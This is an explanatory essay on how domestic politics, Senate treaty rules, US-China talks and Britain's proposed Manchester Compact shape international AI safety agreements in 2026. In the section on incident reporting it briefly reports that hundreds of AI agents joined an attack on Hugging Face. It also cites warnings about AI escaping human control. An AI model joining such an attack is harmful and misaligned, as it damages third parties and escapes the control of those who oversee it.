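Suppose Norland and Veria, the two invented countries, negotiate a deadline for reporting serious AI accidents to each other. Norland's parliament wants quick warnings and will accept any deadline of ten days or less. Veria's parliament worries about company secrets and will accept five days or more. The negotiators can agree on anything from five to ten days. If an election in Veria then brings in a parliament that insists on at least 14 days, no deal is possible, even if both governments still want one.

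A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If Veria's negotiator can show that parliament would reject anything under nine days, Norland has to accept nine or ten. But the negotiator may exaggerate, or the win-set may really be so small that the talks fail.

Putnam's opening example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Each policy already had supporters inside the government that adopted it, but they had been too weak to win alone, and foreign pressure helped them succeed. An AI agreement could similarly help officials who already want safety rules.

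Approval at home doesn't always require a formal vote. Chinese leaders need the support of other senior officials but not of voters. A British government must put most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay one, but a prime minister with a solid majority can usually expect to win. The same gap between left and right therefore limits an American president more than a British prime minister.

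### How many senators does a treaty need?

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote. If each party holds 50 seats and 90% of one party's senators agree, that party supplies 45 votes. The treaty then needs 22 votes from the other party, or 44% of its senators.

The Senate will be less evenly divided from January 2027. Democrats flipped nine Republican seats in November, according to *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’* (Rosenberg, 2026). They will have 56 seats, including two independents who caucus with them. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote.

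| Senate | Democrats who agree | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 45 of 50 | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Until January 2027 | 42 of 47 | 25 of 53 (47%) |
| From January 2027 | 50 of 56 | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| From January 2027, with no Democrat opposed | 56 of 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

If about nine in ten Democrats agree, the election cut the number of Republican votes needed to approve a treaty from 25 to 17. That helps less if the Republicans who lost were the ones most willing to cross party lines. Republicans can still block any treaty on their own, because 34 votes are enough.

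*FOUR REPUBLICAN VOTES TO GET THINGS DONE* (Crawford, 2026) identifies Josh Hawley, Jim Banks, Bernie Moreno and Eric Schmitt as four Republican senators who have worked with Democrats on corporate power, technology and the cost of living. With all 56 Democrats, they could provide the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, the Senate practice of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Approving a treaty would require seven more Republican votes.

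Public opinion gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to get 67 votes in the Senate. If senators split the way their parties' voters did, about 68 would support Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but only about 52 would support coordinating AI standards with allies. The parties' voters were fairly close together on both proposals. Coordination would fail because neither party's voters were enthusiastic, so a two-thirds rule can defeat an agreement even where there is hardly any ideological gap.

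Senators listen to donors, party leaders and primary voters as well as the polls. Only the president can negotiate a treaty and submit it to the Senate. Donald Trump is president until January 2029, so a Democratic Senate majority can't produce an AI treaty that he doesn't want before then.

Democrats could try to pass domestic rules instead, but Trump can veto them. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates that overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, if everyone votes. So a safety law that Trump opposes needs as many Senate votes as a treaty, plus two-thirds of the House.

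### Agreements that skip the Senate

American presidents often avoid the treaty process. In an *executive agreement*, the president uses existing powers to commit the country without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Sometimes Congress authorizes the deal by ordinary legislation, as it has for many trade agreements. A president can also make a political commitment, which has no legal force.

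International agreements that a US president joins without a Senate vote are easier to make and usually easier to drop. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again after returning to office. Trump also abandoned Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, less than three years after it was made.

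The Paris agreement's rules did slow Trump down. A country couldn't give notice until three years after the agreement took effect and then had to wait another year, so the first American withdrawal became final only in November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. An AI agreement could include a similar delay, but AI changes so quickly that negotiators might not want to bind their countries for four years.

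Senate approval doesn't guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without a new Senate vote. In January 2026, Trump also ordered US withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. A treaty's main advantage is political, because if 67 senators support it, some of them probably belong to the next president's party.

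Democrats and Republicans can also unite against a deal, as they did on climate. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones such as China. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate for approval. The Senate would probably also oppose an AI treaty that slowed American companies but not Chinese ones.

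The US Senate can approve a narrow climate agreement even when Republicans and Democrats disagree about climate change. In 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment, which cuts the use of certain gases in refrigerators and air conditioners. Twenty-one Republicans supported it, partly because American manufacturers already made substitutes and wanted to sell them. AI companies could similarly help win Republican support for a safety agreement if they decided that common standards were in their interest.

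### Could Trump get a deal that a Democrat couldn't?

Richard Nixon's reputation as an anti-communist made it hard to accuse him of weakness when he visited China in 1972. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) finds that hawks, who take a hard line toward rivals, also have an advantage over doves in getting arms control treaties approved, but that doves can overcome it by making concessions to other politicians.

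The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's missile treaty with the Soviet Union 93 to 5 in 1988. Obama had to work much harder for New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. In 2010, while senators were considering the treaty, his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved New START 71 to 26, with 13 Republican votes.

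Trump is a hawk on AI, and many Republican voters seem to have followed him when he embraced the industry. They would probably follow him again if he supported limits on the strongest systems. Most Democrats already want stricter rules, though some would hesitate to give him a victory. He may therefore be able to win domestic approval for a wider range of international agreements than any Democratic president could, but so far he has shown little interest in doing so.

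A Democratic president would have to offer Republican senators something to win their votes for a deal with China. The president might offer more money for military AI, or tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, since Republican voters like export restrictions. But Chinese leaders would resent both, and either could lead them to reject the deal. Obama mostly avoided this problem with Russia because it was modernizing its own weapons.

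### What do negotiators have to agree on?

Governments can cooperate on AI accidents and misuse without agreeing about AI's future. One government may think AI will soon outperform people at most work while another thinks the industry is mostly hype, but both might fear that criminals will use a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers, or that a faulty AI agent will shut down a port. They could agree to report such events.

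The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this with nuclear weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Later presidents of both parties kept the 1971 deal, an executive agreement, perhaps because it cost almost nothing and nobody campaigned against it.

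Limits on training, the process that gives a model its abilities, would be harder to agree on. A government could cap the computing power that companies use or forbid certain kinds of system. Either rule would mean giving up the income, discoveries and military uses that the forbidden systems could have provided. Norland might accept that loss to avoid a disaster. Veria might sign a ban on superintelligence because it doesn't expect anyone to build it, but it would have little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

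| Agreement | What both governments need to believe | What they can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | AI accidents or misuse could hurt them | How capable AI will become |
| Shared safety tests | Some models may have dangerous abilities, and tests can find them | When AI will match people at most work |
| Limits on training | Stronger systems could be too dangerous to build, and each side can check on the other | Whether today's AI is good for society |

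For the last row, a government has to think both that AI could be powerful and that even the winner of a race might lose control of it. If it believes only the first, it has a good reason to race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He used this very strong belief in AI's capability to argue against slowing down.

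In the United States, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans expected superhuman AI in 2025, so doubt on the left about AI capability doesn't look like the main obstacle to a treaty limiting training. Disagreement about the danger of racing matters more. Between countries, different beliefs about capability may be a bigger problem. If many Chinese officials think human-level AI is far off, they may see an American proposal to limit it as a trick to slow down useful technology.

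Incident reporting also needs some shared beliefs about capability, because someone has to define what counts as an incident. Hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An official who takes loss of control seriously would want to hear about that at once, while one who thinks of AI agents as ordinary software might file it as a routine security breach.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

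Talks between the United States and China have so far been modest. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in late September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

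*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the US-China dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments could apparently cooperate on incidents without using the same word for the technology.

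*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of AI's threats to humanity with Xi's more measured tone. At the summit, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". This doesn't show that he would accept limits on Chinese companies, because such statements are easy for a leader to make and China plans to spread AI through its whole economy.

The channel was still vague weeks later. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a reporting threshold, officials can withhold an embarrassing incident and say it wasn't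 serious enough.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and they argue in the title that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis. That seems right for accidents, but it's less clear that talking would lead to limits on AI. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

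AI companies face the same problem. One company can slow down for a while, but it will find it hard to continue if its rivals, at home or in China, don't slow down too. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk. Sam Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development that month and said competitive pressure didn't justify recklessness.

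### Who do Americans think is winning?

American voters mostly don't share the assumption that their country is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June survey, three times as many people said China was more advanced in developing AI as said the United States was.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
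| China is more advanced | 43% | 30% | 36% |
| The two are about equal | 16% | 20% | 18% |
| The United States is more advanced | 9% | 17% | 12% |
| Not sure | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| It is extremely or very important for the US to lead | 34% | 54% | 43% |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead in AI, but much less likely to think American leadership mattered a great deal. If fear of losing drove support for the race, the party more worried that China was ahead would probably care more about leading. Republicans may care more because of how they see national power more broadly, or because Trump has repeatedly told them that AI is a race.

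The figures don't measure how either group would react to an agreement. Someone who thinks China is ahead might welcome limits that stop it from going further, or might reject a freeze because it would leave China in the lead. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which implies that he thinks they are still behind. If he is right, a freeze might favor the United States more than many voters would expect.

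A third of Americans said they weren't sure who was ahead in AI, and the share was almost the same in both parties. They could be open to persuasion by politicians on either side. Age matters about as much as party. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 56% said leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Nearly half of Republicans care less about leading in AI, with 32% calling it only somewhat important and 14% calling it not too important or not at all important. These Republicans might be open to an argument for mutual limits, though it's unclear whether they still would be if Trump called such limits surrender to China.

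### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a broader agreement than the one Trump and Xi made. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September, Burnham first proposed using it to seek a global AI deal, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30, he named the proposed deal the "Manchester Compact" and called for four guardrails.

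The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is used for good purposes, such as medicine, and kept from bad actors.

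Burnham's reasons rest on strong beliefs about AI's capability. He warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and said this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But a government could accept most of his guardrails without sharing any of those beliefs, because reporting and outside checks also make sense to someone who thinks AI is unreliable and badly tested.

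That makes the compact easier to sign but also weaker, because none of the four guardrails limits training. The demand that people can always step in could limit it if governments took it literally and stopped companies from building systems they couldn't control. Much depends on the details of new international standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami.

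The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Trump could therefore join the compact without Senate approval, and his successor could ignore it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the backing of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

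The obvious alternative would be a "coalition of the willing", a phrase from the Greek article's headline. A smaller group of countries could move faster and agree on more, but rules that leave out the two countries with the leading AI companies wouldn't cover the systems that worry Burnham most.

The governments of India and Brazil, which are also G20 members, see AI as a way to develop their economies and depend less on foreign companies, so they may refuse rules that seem to protect the countries that already lead in AI. In Pew's June survey, 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said AI would increase the gap between rich and poor countries. An agreement that offers access to AI for medicine and science, as Burnham's last guardrail might, could persuade poorer countries to join.

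Burnham is seeking this agreement before passing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Passing a British law first could scare off companies while changing little elsewhere, but without one, Britain will be asking other countries to accept rules it hasn't yet written into its own law.

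The United Nations includes nearly every country, but Trump has rejected anything he considers global control of AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel could reduce disagreement about what AI can do by giving negotiators the same evidence to start from. However, the UN has had a climate science panel since 1988, and American voters are still split over climate change.

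The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks on September 23, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. The United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, so neither has to accept a binding one. That week, Trump rejected worldwide control of AI but accepted a channel with China. He seems open to small deals between the two powers but not to large ones that other countries help run.

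### Do voters matter?

There's a good case that these differences don't matter much for international agreements. Trump and Xi agreed on their channel without asking any legislature. Trump keeps opposing a slowdown even though just over half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, and Fortune reports that 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. If voters cared much about the issue, he would presumably worry more about that figure. Party leaders also seem to shape their supporters' views of AI, so public opinion may partly result from what leaders want.

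AI was also only one issue among many in the November elections. Chuck Schumer, whom Democratic senators chose to lead the new majority, said voters had asked for "economic populism". Rosenberg's summary of the party's plans for its first 100 days mentions tariffs, health coverage for poorer Americans and the war with Iran, but not AI.

But the issue became more important to voters during 2026. People voted to restrict data centers in dozens of local ballots, and data centers were an issue in major races. Groups that want more AI safety became serious campaign funders. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, according to Fortune, so both could gain by taking it up. None of this directly measures how much voters care. Pollsters would have to ask people repeatedly which issues decide their votes.

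Voters probably matter least when leaders set up something easy to arrange, such as an incident channel. They matter more to a treaty, since at least 11 Republican senators would have to defend their votes at home. They may matter most after an agreement is in place. A president who inherits an AI deal can usually withdraw by sending a letter, so the deal's survival depends on whether that president's supporters would mind.
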